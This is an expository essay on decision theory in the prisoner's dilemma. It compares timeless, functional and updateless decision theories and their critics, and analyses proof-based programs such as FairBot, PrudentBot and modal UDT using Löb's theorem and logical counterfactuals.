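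The same reasoning shows when a timeless reasoner should have cooperated in Hofstadter's experiment. Suppose that m of the twenty people reach their answers by the same computation and everyone else defects. Each of the m earns 3(m - 1) dollars if they all cooperate and 19 dollars if they all defect, so cooperating is better for them when m is at least eight. If six of the other people cooperate anyway, m must be at least ten.

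None of the replies that Hofstadter describes used his argument. A friend who accepted it but knew that nobody else did should therefore have defected. If only one of the fourteen defectors had cooperated instead, that person would have received $18 rather than $43.

### The resemblance to Hamilton's rule

The same inequality appears in biology. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton showed that natural selection can favour helping a relative when rb > c, where r is the genetic relatedness of the helper and the recipient, b is the recipient's gain in reproduction, and c is the helper's loss. Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins, so if b is 3 and c is 1, selection would favour helping a sibling but not a cousin.

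In both cases, a cooperator always gives something up, and cooperation is advantageous only if cooperators are likely enough to meet others who behave the same way. Natural selection depends on the payoffs whether or not anyone has calculated them.

But r means different things in the two rules. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is to carry the gene than a random member of the population. If pairs form at random, relatedness is 0, however common the gene is. In the timeless calculation, r is the full probability that the opponent runs the same computation, so it can be high even when pairs form at random.

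Suppose that 60% of a large population are timeless reasoners who know this figure but can't recognise one another, and that everyone else always defects. Pairs form at random, so r is 0.6 and the timeless reasoners all cooperate. They average 3 × 0.6 - 1 = 0.8, which is better than the 0 they would get if they all defected. But the defectors average 1.8, so their share would grow under any process that rewards higher payoffs. If the timeless reasoners' share fell below a third, they would start to defect too, and everyone would get 0.

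### Which computations count as the same?

The main objection to the theory is that r has no clear meaning unless we can say when two players run the same computation. There is no agreed criterion for this, and people are harder to classify than exact copies.

If we describe Row's computation in enough detail to include every memory that Row consults, no other human runs it and r is 0. If we describe it only as "compare the expected payoffs and choose the larger", many more people run it. But that description is too broad to determine the move, because it also fits the causal decision theorist, who compares 3p - 1 with 3p and defects. Several reasonable descriptions may lie between these extremes and give different values of r, some above 1/3 and some below.

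Yudkowsky doubts that most human opponents use timeless decision theory. He has said that this doubt would be his main reason if he defected against another person in a true one-shot dilemma. Most people who have studied the game have learned that they should defect, and he regards those who cooperate out of honour as running a different algorithm. He added that nobody should take ethical advice from this answer, since such dilemmas almost never occur in real life.

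Altair is more optimistic and thinks it is often reasonable to believe that an opponent will choose as you do. But two people can often make the same move without running the same computation. Among Hofstadter's twenty friends, a random pair made the same move about 56% of the time. If people chose independently and each had a 70% chance of defecting, a pair would match 58% of the time. The agreement between his friends therefore gives no reason to think that any of them were, in effect, choosing for the others.

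The theory doesn't require the computations to be identical. If Column runs Row's computation and then does the opposite, setting the output to "cooperate" gives Row -1 and setting it to "defect" gives Row 3, so Row should defect. The theory can handle this case because, according to a rule that Gary Drescher quotes in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), Row's choice also determines other computations that depend on Row's.

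This replaces the question of sameness with one about dependence, which is no easier to answer. Row's ability to infer Column's move from its own can't be enough to establish dependence. Suppose Column cooperates if and only if some enormous number is prime, and a perfectly reliable predictor tells Row the two moves will match. Row can then infer from its own cooperation that the number is prime. But it would be strange for Row to cooperate in order to make the number prime, so the theory has to distinguish this inference from the one Row makes about a copy of itself.

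Both men acknowledged that the theory was incomplete here. Yudkowsky admitted that his treatment of imperfect simulations was ad hoc. Altair wrote that deciding where to put logical nodes, and which probabilities to attach to them, "is not yet an algorithmic process". In the examples so far, a person who already understands the situation draws the arrows. That choice settles most of what is in dispute, and the remaining calculation is easy.

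### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky later replaced timeless decision theory with functional decision theory. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) say an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best outcome. A wiki article on *Timeless Decision Theory*, last edited in February 2025, lists the newer theory as its replacement.

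Against an exact copy, the two theories give the same answer for the same reason, but the new wording makes it easier to count different players as similar. A function assigns an output to each input, and two players could compute the same function through different steps, as an abacus and a pocket calculator do when they multiply. We would still have to decide how much of the players' behaviour the function covers, because they might make the same move in every prisoner's dilemma but choose differently in some other game.

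The theory also applies to predictions, as in Newcomb's problem. A person can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the person would take that box alone. Under the theory, taking only the opaque box is worth an average of $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. As in the prisoner's dilemma, this assumes that the prediction depends on the function the person is computing and is not merely correlated with the person's choice. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that functional decision theory does better than causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem and better than evidential decision theory in the smoking lesion case.

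The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz criticised the proposal in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). To compare two moves, an agent has to suppose that the same mathematical function outputs each in turn, but the function outputs only one of them, so the other supposition is mathematically impossible. Schwarz points out that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate the probabilities of outcomes under such a supposition, a problem they had flagged as the main open question for their theory. Soares and Fallenstein discuss two approaches in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, one that uses graphs and one that searches for proofs.

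Schwarz also wonders why the agent needs to suppose anything impossible. It could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who cooperates in this problem, or the kind who defects. Both kinds are possible, so neither supposition involves a mathematical contradiction. This works well when the opponent is an exact copy, because if Row is the kind of agent who cooperates, its copy is too. But if the opponent is only similar, Row still needs to know whether they are the same kind of agent, which is the original problem restated.

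Defenders of the theory can reply that an agent can act well in clear cases without a general criterion, and can use a probability for the rest. This is reasonable for copies and for opponents that plainly ignore Row. It is less convincing for people, because Row can't assign a probability that another person runs "the same computation" without knowing what would make that true. Players who can read each other's code can avoid this problem, since FairBot can prove that another program will cooperate without first deciding whether the two are the same.

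## What does updateless decision theory change?

Timeless decision theory changes what an agent supposes when it compares two moves. *Updateless decision theory* (UDT) also has the agent follow the policy that was best before it observed anything, even if its observations now make another move look better. Against an exact copy with the same information, UDT recommends cooperation for the same reason as the timeless theory. The two theories can disagree when a player learns something before choosing, such as the other player's move.

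### Moving second

Suppose that Column moves first and Row sees the move before replying. Column is good at predicting Row, and cooperates only if it expects Row to cooperate in return. Once Column has cooperated, Row can get 3 by defecting or 2 by cooperating, so an agent that chooses the best reply to what it has seen will defect. Column foresees this and defects, Row defects too, and both get 0. If Row were an agent that reciprocates, Column would foresee that and cooperate, and both would get 2.

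Reciprocating can be better than always defecting even if Column's predictions are imperfect. Let a be the probability that Column correctly predicts how Row would answer cooperation. An agent that reciprocates gets 2 when Column is right and 0 when Column wrongly expects defection, so it averages 2a. An agent that always defects gets 3 when Column is wrong and 0 otherwise, so it averages 3(1 - a). Reciprocating is better when 2a > 3(1 - a), which simplifies to a > 0.6. At 90% accuracy, reciprocating averages 1.8 and defecting averages 0.3, but at 55% accuracy, reciprocating averages 1.1 and defecting averages 1.35.

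Column could be an ordinary causal decision theorist. Column's payoff from cooperating first is 2 if Row reciprocates and -1 if Row doesn't. Defecting gives 0, so Column should cooperate if the chance that Row reciprocates is more than 1/3.

A causal decision theorist can still object, as in the case of the copy, that Row loses a point by reciprocating. As Schwarz notes in *On Functional Decision Theory*, decision theorists commonly hold that being irrational can be to one's advantage. One of his examples is blackmail. Paying may be the less harmful choice once a threat arrives, but a blackmailer has no reason to threaten someone who would rather accept ruin than pay.

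### Dai's procedure

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, approached the problem as a question about design. He imagined being a program that can read its own source code and has to choose an output. "Run your code" is no answer, he wrote, because the question is what the code should be. His proposal uses the following symbols, with W in place of his P for the world-programs:

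- **S** is the agent's own program.
- **X** is its input, a string that records all its memories and observations.
- **Y** is an output it could give, such as "cooperate".
- **W₁, W₂, ...** are *world-programs*, complete descriptions of universes that the agent cares about. Some of them run S at some point.
- **E₁, E₂, ...** are *execution histories*, records of everything that happens when each world-program runs.
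- **U(E₁, E₂, ...)** is the value that the agent places on a combination of histories.
- **P_Y(E₁, E₂, ...)** is the probability of that combination on the supposition that S outputs Y when given X.

The agent outputs the Y that maximises

Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, ...) × U(E₁, E₂, ...),

where the sum covers every combination of histories.

To find P_Y, the agent works out what would happen wherever a world-program runs S on X. It also considers programs that don't run S but whose behaviour depends logically on S's output, such as a differently written program that always gives the same answers as S, or one that returns only the first digit of S's answer.

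In the sequential dilemma, the world-program contains both Column's prediction and Row's reply. If S outputs "defect" when its input is "Column cooperated", Column usually predicts this and defects. The formula therefore compares 2a with 3(1 - a), rather than 2 with 3, even when Row has already seen Column cooperate.

### Using evidence without updating on it

An updateless agent still responds to evidence. Its input X determines which output it is choosing, but the agent doesn't use X to rule out world-programs or change their weights. Dai shows that this often gives the same answer as ordinary updating.

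In his example, an urn contains five red and five white balls. The agent predicts the colour of each ball before it is drawn, and a scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities. Suppose the first ball is red. The agent's output on the input "red" doesn't affect its score in the runs where the first ball is white, so only the runs that begin with red matter to the choice. In those runs, the second ball is red 4/9 of the time, so the best answer is 4/9. An agent that updated on the first ball would give the same answer.

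The two methods give different answers when an output also affects worlds that the observation seems to rule out. This happens in the sequential dilemma because Column predicts what Row would do after seeing cooperation, even when Column goes on to defect.

### Where it differs from timeless decision theory

The sequential dilemma has the same structure as *Parfit's hitchhiker*, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A selfish driver finds an equally selfish traveller dying in the desert and offers a lift to town in return for $100 on arrival. The driver is very good at detecting lies. Once in town, the traveller has no selfish reason to pay, so the driver leaves behind anyone who would reconsider then. Yudkowsky said in 2009 that timeless decision theory solves this problem, so he would presumably have said the same about the sequential dilemma.

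But *Operationalizing FDT* shows that whether the traveller pays depends on how functional decision theory is defined. In a functional decision theorist's graph, an arrow runs from "does my algorithm pay?" to "I am in town", because the driver predicts the algorithm. If the theory holds the observation "I am in town" fixed, the traveller saves $100 by refusing to pay. If it lets the traveller forget that observation, refusing means staying in the desert, so the traveller pays. This choice of definition doesn't arise in causal decision theory, because the effects of an act lie in the future and nobody can have observed them yet.

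A timeless agent that moves second therefore reciprocates only if its theory includes a rule for forgetting Column's move. An updateless agent doesn't need such a rule because it never conditions on the move.

Vladimir Nesov's *counterfactual mugging* separates the theories more clearly. In Dai's version, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid $100 on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just costs the agent $100, but a policy of paying gains an average of $4,950 per toss, so UDT recommends it. Forgetting the effects of its own decision doesn't lead a timeless agent to pay, because the coin toss isn't one of those effects. Yudkowsky thought the right answer was to pay, but admitted he had no general theory that gave this answer.

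The same thing can happen with the payoffs of the dilemma. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two players can give up 1 point to give the other 3, and each helps only if the other would have helped in its place. Players with a policy of helping average (3 - 1)/2 = 1, while players who refuse average 0. If the coin makes Row the helper, Row knows that it will get nothing back, so a timeless agent in Row's position refuses, while an updateless agent still helps.

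### Choosing a whole policy

Dai's formula chooses one output for one input. In 2010 he found a problem that this approach can't reliably solve. An agent learns that somebody has copied it and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses A or B. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

The copy that sees "1" has to estimate what its choice implies about the other copy:

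- Suppose that choosing A implies that the other copy chooses A. By symmetry, choosing B implies that the other chooses B. Both options then seem to be worth $0.
- Suppose instead that choosing A implies that the other copy chooses B. By symmetry, choosing B implies that the other chooses A. Both options then seem to be worth $10, so the agent might as well choose A. The other copy reasons in the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

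Dai's revision, UDT 1.1, sets the input aside at first and compares complete mappings from inputs to outputs:

| Output for copy 1 | Output for copy 2 | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two mappings tie for best, and the agent takes whichever comes first on its list. Both copies run the same code, so they pick the same mapping. Each then looks up its own number, and one chooses A while the other chooses B.

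People disagreed about how often the revision is necessary. One reader pointed out that the original procedure would succeed if the agent's estimates of logical consequences happened to be right, but another replied that this amounted to assuming the answer. According to a comment on *CDT=EDT=UDT*, the original version can probably coordinate agents who observe different things, but some cases seem to need UDT 1.1.

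In the sequential dilemma, Row's policy must specify a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection. The table gives Row's average payoff for each policy when Column's predictions are 90% accurate.

| Reply to cooperation | Reply to defection | Row's average |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Defect | 1.8 |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 1.7 |
| Defect | Defect | 0.3 |
| Defect | Cooperate | -0.6 |

UDT 1.1 picks the first policy. Always cooperating does almost as well because Column rarely mistakes a cooperator for a defector, but it earns -1 when that happens.

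Choosing a whole policy can also lead one copy to accept a loss. If the temptation payoff is 7 instead of 3, two copies with different numbers can do better than mutual cooperation. Copy 1 defects and copy 2 cooperates, which gives them 7 and -1, an average of 3 instead of 2. Copy 2 still cooperates after seeing its number, provided the agent values the two copies' payoffs equally.

That proviso is built into the formula. U assigns values to the histories of whole worlds, so it can't represent a copy's wish that the points go to itself rather than to its twin. Copies with the same U rank every outcome the same way, so they have no conflict of interest. Strictly, then, they aren't playing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player prefers the outcome where it exploits the other. Dai later listed U's inability to represent such self-centred preferences among the theory's unsolved problems,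 because people do seem to have them.

### An opponent with different goals

*UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* treats games in which all players have the same utility function as the limit of what UDT can solve. In these games, all players using UDT is an equilibrium that gives them the highest expected utility available, so an agent can use UDT without first proving that the others do. The prisoner's dilemma falls outside this result because its players value the same outcomes differently.

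Dai raised the problem of different players in the comments on his original proposal. In his example, two people each build an AI, and the AIs play a single dilemma without seeing each other's source code. Each builder receives their own AI's score. Dai thought the builders would defect if they played the game themselves, because their decisions were independent. Each would therefore want an AI that defected too, even if that required a special exception in its decision theory.

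Yudkowsky replied that Dai couldn't apply the same argument to both builders and also call their decisions logically independent. The builders are physically separate, but if both are trying to work out the smart thing to do, their answers are related. He said a player should cooperate only if doing so makes the opponent's cooperation sufficiently more likely. With the payoffs used here, the increase must exceed 1/3, the same threshold as in evidential decision theory.

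Dai then imagined a builder with a brain lesion that makes him defect without affecting his skill as a programmer. If everyone else built an AI that cooperated, this man would exploit them all. Another commenter answered that the builder was just lucky, and that people can't get the same result by deciding to defect. Dai accepted that cooperation might be possible if the programs could prove what their source code was, but he thought it was not enough to know only that both use the same decision theory.

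These arguments depend on how strongly the two decisions are linked, which P_Y should capture. Dai's proposal doesn't include a way to calculate this. He assumed that the agent had a "mathematical intuition subroutine" for estimating logical consequences, and described the handling of mathematical uncertainty as an open problem. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper in *The Journal of Philosophy*, acknowledges the same gap in functional decision theory. UDT can therefore justify either move against a different program, depending on an estimate that the theory doesn't provide.

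Choosing a policy in advance doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Dai briefly considered a program that does whatever its creator would have wanted it to do. He conjectured that if the creator was a causal decision theorist, the program would take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem but defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

### Which kind of cooperation?

Even if two updateless agents can predict each other perfectly, they still have to agree on how to share the gains from cooperation. Under Kalai and colleagues' folk theorem, conditional commitments can support unequal arrangements as well as equal ones.

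Suppose that Row adopts a *demanding* policy of cooperating 40% of the time if Column always cooperates, and always defecting otherwise. Column then averages 0.4 × 2 - 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 by always cooperating, and can't get more than 0 otherwise. If Column always cooperates, Row averages 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.6. An *even-handed* policy would be to cooperate fully if the other player does, and otherwise to defect.

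The table gives Row's payoff first. A Column that "adapts" works out Row's policy and makes the best reply to it.

| | Column is even-handed | Column is demanding | Column adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row is even-handed** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Row is demanding** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2.6, 0.2 |

A player does best by being demanding if its opponent adapts to the demand, but if the opponent doesn't adapt, both players get nothing. The opponent's willingness to adapt makes the demand profitable, even though adapting seems sensible.

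Yudkowsky had noticed a related difficulty before Dai's proposal. He wrote that timeless decision theory worked when the other agent's decision depended only on his own choice, or when the situation was symmetrical. But he couldn't use it to decide what to do if each agent wanted its decision to depend on *how* the other's decision depended on its own. Symmetry picks out mutual cooperation in an ordinary dilemma between similar reasoners, but it helps much less when the players differ or can propose unequal terms.

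### Races to commit

If adapting invites demands, each player would like to settle its policy first and leave the other to adapt. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how agents that care only about the expected consequences of their actions may want to commit as soon as possible, and how committing too early can be disastrous. If both players rush to adopt the demanding policy, each gets 0.

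UDT agents can still end up in the race, even though they act on the policy that was best from the start. An agent has to think to find that policy, and it may discover the other agent's policy along the way. The order that matters is then the order in *logical time*, which is roughly how much each agent has worked out when it settles its policy. An agent that predicts its opponent's demand and then makes the best reply has moved second, even if both agents act at the same clock time.

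One response is to make agents updateless about the results of their own reasoning as well as their observations. A comment on *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* describes such an agent, which commits early in logical time whenever this increases its expected utility, so even a predictor with little computing power can foresee what it will do. This predictability would help Row in the sequential dilemma, where Row wants Column to know that it will reciprocate. In the bargaining problem, the same policy gives both agents a reason to commit while they still know little about each other.

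*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally proposed that an agent could resist pressure by not simulating its opponent until it had committed itself. In April 2025 its author added a note that reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and claimed only that the proposal might still stop a small conflict between two commitments from growing into a disaster. That would help if, for example, each player demanded slightly more than half of the gains, but it doesn't remove the incentive to commit early.

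### Dependence on the prior

An updateless agent chooses its policy using its *prior*, the probabilities it assigns before it observes anything. In the bargaining example, let h be Row's prior probability that Column adapts, and suppose Column is even-handed if it doesn't adapt. The even-handed policy earns Row 2 in both cases. The demanding policy earns 2.6h on average, so it is better when h is more than about 0.77.

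If both players start with h at 0.8, each expects 2.08 from being demanding and 2 from being even-handed, so both make demands and get 0. Row could plan to give in if Column is also demanding, but if Column foresaw this, it would have more reason to be demanding. An agent that updated on Column's policy would accept 0.2 instead of 0. An updateless agent may refuse, because giving in would have looked like a bad policy from the start.

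Keeping to the original plan helped Row in the sequential dilemma, and it is valuable when others can predict the agent and its prior is about right. But when the prior is badly wrong, the same feature can lead the agent to keep following a poor plan after it has seen that the plan is failing.

### Dai's later doubts

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai wrote that he was no longer sure UDT was on the right track. It had first seemed to solve several problems at once, including Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and cooperation with a psychological twin. He listed seven open problems, among them commitment races, self-centred preferences and how to define logical counterfactuals. Another was that people, unlike the agent in his proposal, can't inspect their own source code to work out how their decisions relate to anyone else's.

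Dai was also troubled by a population of mostly timeless or updateless agents, with a few causal decision theorists whom nobody can identify. If they meet in random pairs, the causal agents do better, for the same reason that unrecognised defectors did better among timeless reasoners. Dai concluded that a causal agent wouldn't necessarily want to become more like an updateless one. A commenter replied that this problem isn't specific to UDT, because an agent always benefits when others believe that their choices are linked to its own and it knows that they aren't.

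The researcher Vanessa Kosoy thought Dai was too pessimistic. She thought the intuition behind UDT was largely correct, even though the early attempts to formalise it were not. She also argued that it always makes sense for agents with self-centred preferences to commit in advance to caring about their copies, so rational copies should settle their disagreements among themselves.

Kosoy also outlined a form of bargaining in which each agent starts by demanding its best possible payoff and gradually lowers its demands until some group of agents can guarantee what its members are asking for. Two very similar agents would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but two that lowered their demands at very different speeds might both defect. The work was unpublished, and she corrected some of her claims during the discussion. She first said her agents would reach outcomes where no agent could do better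 without another doing worse, but later found that this could fail with more than two agents, even if they were identical.

In Kosoy's scheme, how fast an agent lowers its demands depends partly on its prior. Dai said he would find an arbitrary choice of prior unsatisfying. Kosoy answered that no prior could be best in every universe. She had already used the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, to argue that no decision theory could be best in every match. Any sensible theory swerves to avoid a rock, which never swerves. Two players with the same ideal theory would have to treat each other symmetrically, perhaps by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. A rock therefore does better against a player with that theory than a second player with the theory would.

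## Would a timeless or updateless agent act as PrudentBot does?

PrudentBot has no goals. Its code contains two proof searches but no payoffs, because its designers weighed the payoffs before writing it. If exploiting a cooperator yielded 1 instead of 3 and the other payoffs stayed the same, the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. The best reply to CooperateBot would then be to cooperate and get 2, but PrudentBot would still defect and get 1.

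Timeless and updateless agents are meant to choose their moves based on their preferences, so they should cooperate with CooperateBot in the altered game. Somebody has to turn the theories into programs to find out whether these agents would play like PrudentBot in the original game. When Barasz and colleagues announced PrudentBot in 2013, they were still hoping for such a program.

### LaVictoire's tournament

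LaVictoire tried to build a timeless player in 2012, in a series of forum posts about an imaginary tournament. Each program receives its opponent's code and the game's code, including the payoffs, and has an inference module that deduces what other programs will do.

His first attempt considers only fixed moves. It deduces how the opponent would play against CooperateBot and against DefectBot, and copies whichever of the two would score more. Two such players defect against each other, because each deduces that the other would defect against both bots, so cooperating seems to be worth -1 and defecting 0.

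His improved player also considers programs that deduce the opponent's move and answer it by a fixed rule. The dilemma allows four such rules: always cooperate, always defect, match the opponent's move, or do the opposite. The player works out which rule would score best against this opponent. It then checks whether the opponent would treat it the same way as a program that follows that rule. If so, it makes the move the rule requires.

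Against a copy, the best rule is to match its move, which scores 2. Each player has to deduce that the other will cooperate while the other is trying to deduce the same thing. Löb's theorem resolves this circularity as it does for two FairBots, and both players cooperate. LaVictoire later added a warning that the main result was flawed as written. He first thought the flaw was fatal, but then found a fix.

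This player takes the payoffs into account, which makes it more like a decision theory than PrudentBot is. It considers how the opponent would treat some simpler program, much as PrudentBot does with DefectBot, but it never considers what would happen if it made a different move. LaVictoire designed it this way to avoid a problem that arises when a program reasons about its own alternatives.

LaVictoire and his co-authors began working on modal agents at a workshop in April 2013, and their announcement of PrudentBot lists these posts among earlier work on the subject.

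### Updateless decision theory as a search for proofs

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, describes an agent that does reason about its own alternatives. The agent, A, is part of a larger program, U, which represents the world and outputs A's payoff. A can read the code of both. In its simplest form, A does the following:

1. For each possible move, find a proof that "if A makes this move, U outputs u" for some number u.
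2. Make the move with the highest u.

Slepnev gives A an *oracle*, an imaginary device that tells it whether a proof exists, so that its searches always end.

If A plays against an exact copy, U uses A's output for both moves. PA can therefore prove from U's code that A gets 2 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects. A should compare these numbers and cooperate, but it may find other proofs first.

In PA, "if P, then Q" is a *material implication*, which is false only when P is true and Q is false. So a conditional is true whenever its first half is false. If A defects, then "if A cooperates, A gets -1" is true, and so is "if A cooperates, A gets a million". If PA can prove that A defects, it can prove both conditionals.

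Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows how such *spurious proofs* can mislead the agent. In his example, one action pays 5 and another pays 10, and the agent takes the 5. The same thing can happen against a copy. Suppose that A tries possible payoffs in a fixed order, starting with -1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, and that PA can prove facts about this order. PA can then reason as follows:

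1. Suppose PA proves that A defects.
2. PA then also proves "if A cooperates, A gets -1", because A doesn't cooperate.
3. A tries -1 first, finds this proof, and values cooperating at -1.
4. A values defecting at 0, which PA can prove from U's code.
5. Since 0 is more than -1, A defects.

PA has now proved that if it can prove that A defects, then A defects. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that A defects. Both copies therefore defect and get 0, although they could have had 2 each. Every sentence A relied on is true, but "If A cooperates, A gets -1" is true only because A defects, and A defects because it found a proof of that sentence.

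### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov solved this by adding a first step in which A immediately makes any move that PA proves A won't make. This became known as "playing chicken with the universe". If PA is sound, the rule never takes effect, because PA would have to prove something false about A's move.

But having the rule in A's code is enough to block the spurious proofs. If PA proved both that cooperating yields 2 and that cooperating yields -1, it could also prove that A doesn't cooperate. The rule would then make A cooperate, so PA would have proved a falsehood. A therefore finds only the values 2 and 0, and cooperates with its copy. Slepnev gives the full argument for Newcomb's problem and notes that it carries over easily to the symmetric prisoner's dilemma.

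The chicken rule prevents A from proving in PA what it will do. Benson-Tilsen describes this as the agent apparently sabotaging its self-knowledge, and says it isn't clear whether an agent that could edit its code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to adapt to agents that use probabilities. The obvious version, taking any action that has probability 0, might give those actions only an infinitesimal probability.

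However, he also proves that something like the chicken rule is unavoidable for a simple class of proof-searching agents. These agents have no separate chicken rule, but their designer can choose the order in which they try payoffs. To guarantee the best outcome, the order must begin, for every action, with a number at least as high as any possible payoff. If PA proved that the agent avoids an action, it would also prove that the action leads to a payoff that high, and the agent would take it. A sound system therefore contains no such proof.

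Researchers later rewrote the agent as a formula of provability logic, a method explained in the tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic*. This version, *modal UDT*, tries payoffs from best to worst, so it doesn't need a separate chicken rule either. In the prisoner's dilemma, it starts with 3 and checks whether PA proves that cooperating leads to this payoff, then whether PA proves that defecting does. It makes the first move for which it finds a proof. If it finds none for either move, it goes on to 2, then 0, then -1. If it finds no proof for any payoff, it makes its default move, which here is to defect.

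### How modal UDT plays

The results below follow from the table of worlds. The last column shows what PrudentBot gets against the same opponent or, in the third row, against a copy of itself.

| Opponent | Modal UDT's move | Opponent's move | Modal UDT's payoff | PrudentBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Defect | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| DefectBot | Defect | Defect | 0 | 0 |
| A copy of itself | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 | 2 |
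| FairBot | Defect | Defect | 0 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | Defect | Defect | 0 | 2 |

Modal UDT plays like PrudentBot in the first three matches but not in the last two. Against CooperateBot, it quickly finds a proof that defecting yields a payoff of 3. Against its copy, it finds no such proof, but it finds one that cooperating yields 2.

FairBot is harder to deal with because it responds to a proof about its opponent's move, not to the move itself. To show that cooperating yields a payoff of 2, modal UDT would therefore have to prove "if I cooperate, PA proves that I cooperate". The corresponding sentence about FairBot is provable because FairBot cooperates only when it has found a proof. But modal UDT's move can depend on searches that fail, and PA can't prove that they fail, so modal UDT finds no proof about any of the payoffs and makes its default move.

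Reordering the searches wouldn't solve this. Modal UDT refers only to its own move and to the opponent's move against it. Barasz and colleagues prove that allowing a modal agent to refer to its own move doesn't change its rank, so modal UDT has rank 0. Their earlier theorem shows that a rank-0 agent can't both defect against CooperateBot and achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot.

A different search order can make the outcome worse, though. If modal UDT checks defecting before cooperating at each payoff, it cooperates with FairBot while FairBot defects. This happens because PA proves that cooperating leads to -1, and the agent acts on the first proof it finds, even if the payoff is the worst available. PrudentBot can't end up with this outcome because it is unexploitable.

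When a reader of his original version asked about opponents that weren't identical to the agent, Slepnev replied that he had no good solution. Another participant thought players with different payoffs would be even harder to handle, and saw no way to begin.

### The CooperateBot puzzle

If you cooperate whenever you can prove that your opponent will cooperate if and only if you do, you will wrongly cooperate with CooperateBot, even though the rule seems obviously correct.

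PA proves that FairBot and CooperateBot cooperate with each other. Any two provable sentences are provably equivalent, so PA also proves "CooperateBot cooperates if and only if FairBot does". Under the rule, FairBot is therefore right to cooperate, even though defecting would have earned it 3 instead of 2.

A program that follows the rule directly makes the same mistake. Suppose it cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will make the same move. CooperateBot always cooperates, so the two moves match exactly when the program cooperates. The program therefore cooperates if PA proves that it does, and by Löb's theorem PA does prove it. A reader of the 2013 announcement proposed a more elaborate program of this kind, and someone pointed out in reply that it would cooperate with CooperateBot for the same reason FairBot does.

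Another reader suggested a repair in which the program first looks for a contradiction in PA and defects if it finds one. Otherwise, it looks for a proof that the moves match. Because PA might be inconsistent, a proof of cooperation no longer guarantees cooperation, which blocks the argument from Löb's theorem. The repaired program defects against CooperateBot and cooperates with its copy. But it is another rank-0 agent, so it can't achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot.

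The rule goes wrong because "if and only if" describes only the moves the two programs actually make. Once FairBot cooperates, "if FairBot defects, CooperateBot defects" is true by material implication, because its first half is false. But CooperateBot *would* still cooperate if FairBot defected, and that is the fact the rule needs to capture.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty about ordinary events, and the forum post *Decision theory* quotes his example. Suppose nobody heated a certain piece of butter to 150°F. Under material implication, it is true that the butter would have melted if somebody had, and also true that it would not have melted.

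An ordinary counterfactual, such as "if the butter had been heated, it would have melted", supposes something that could have happened. But FairBot's move follows from its code by arithmetic, so supposing that it defects against CooperateBot means supposing something mathematically impossible. A statement about what would follow from such a supposition is a *logical counterfactual*. Decision theories need these statements to distinguish a copy of the player from CooperateBot. If a player who cooperates had defected, its copy would have defected too, but CooperateBot would still have cooperated. Material implication can't express this difference, because "if the player defects, the opponent defects" is true for both opponents when the player cooperates.

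Neither timeless decision theory nor Dai's version of UDT has a general way to evaluate logical counterfactuals. Proof-based UDT still uses material implication but prevents PA from proving which move the agent makes. This gives sensible answers when the opponent is a copy of the agent or CooperateBot, but against FairBot the agent finds no useful conditional.

Readers of Slepnev's post suggested other ways to exclude spurious conditionals. One was to reject "if P, then Q" when the shortest way to prove it is to disprove P first. The reply was that proof length depends on details of the formal system, so somebody could tweak the system to make the wrong conditional pass. Another was to imagine a tiny chance that each program acts at random, so that no move is impossible. But for this to work as intended, copies would have to make the same random choices, which isn't realistic in a prisoner's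 dilemma. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) still described logical counterfactuals as a promising path for research.

### Does PrudentBot vindicate these theories?

Barasz and colleagues say that alternatives to causal and evidential decision theory inspired their work, and that the results support some of the intuitions behind superrationality. But PrudentBot's success does not necessarily count against causal decision theory.

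A causal decision theorist choosing a program before the game might well submit PrudentBot too, because the choice affects what the other program does. Suppose the opponent is CooperateBot with probability 20%, DefectBot with probability 30%, and either FairBot or PrudentBot with probability 50%. Submitting DefectBot earns 0.6 on average, FairBot 1.4 and PrudentBot 1.6. Causal decision theory therefore recommends PrudentBot over the other two, without using logical counterfactuals.

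Defenders of the newer theories can reply that choosing a program is a different problem from choosing an act. If two players submit PrudentBot, both programs cooperate. If each player could then privately change their own move, a causal decision theorist would switch to defection, while a timeless agent who thinks the other player is running the same computation would still cooperate. The theorems about PrudentBot don't settle who is right, because they are about the submitted programs, not the players.

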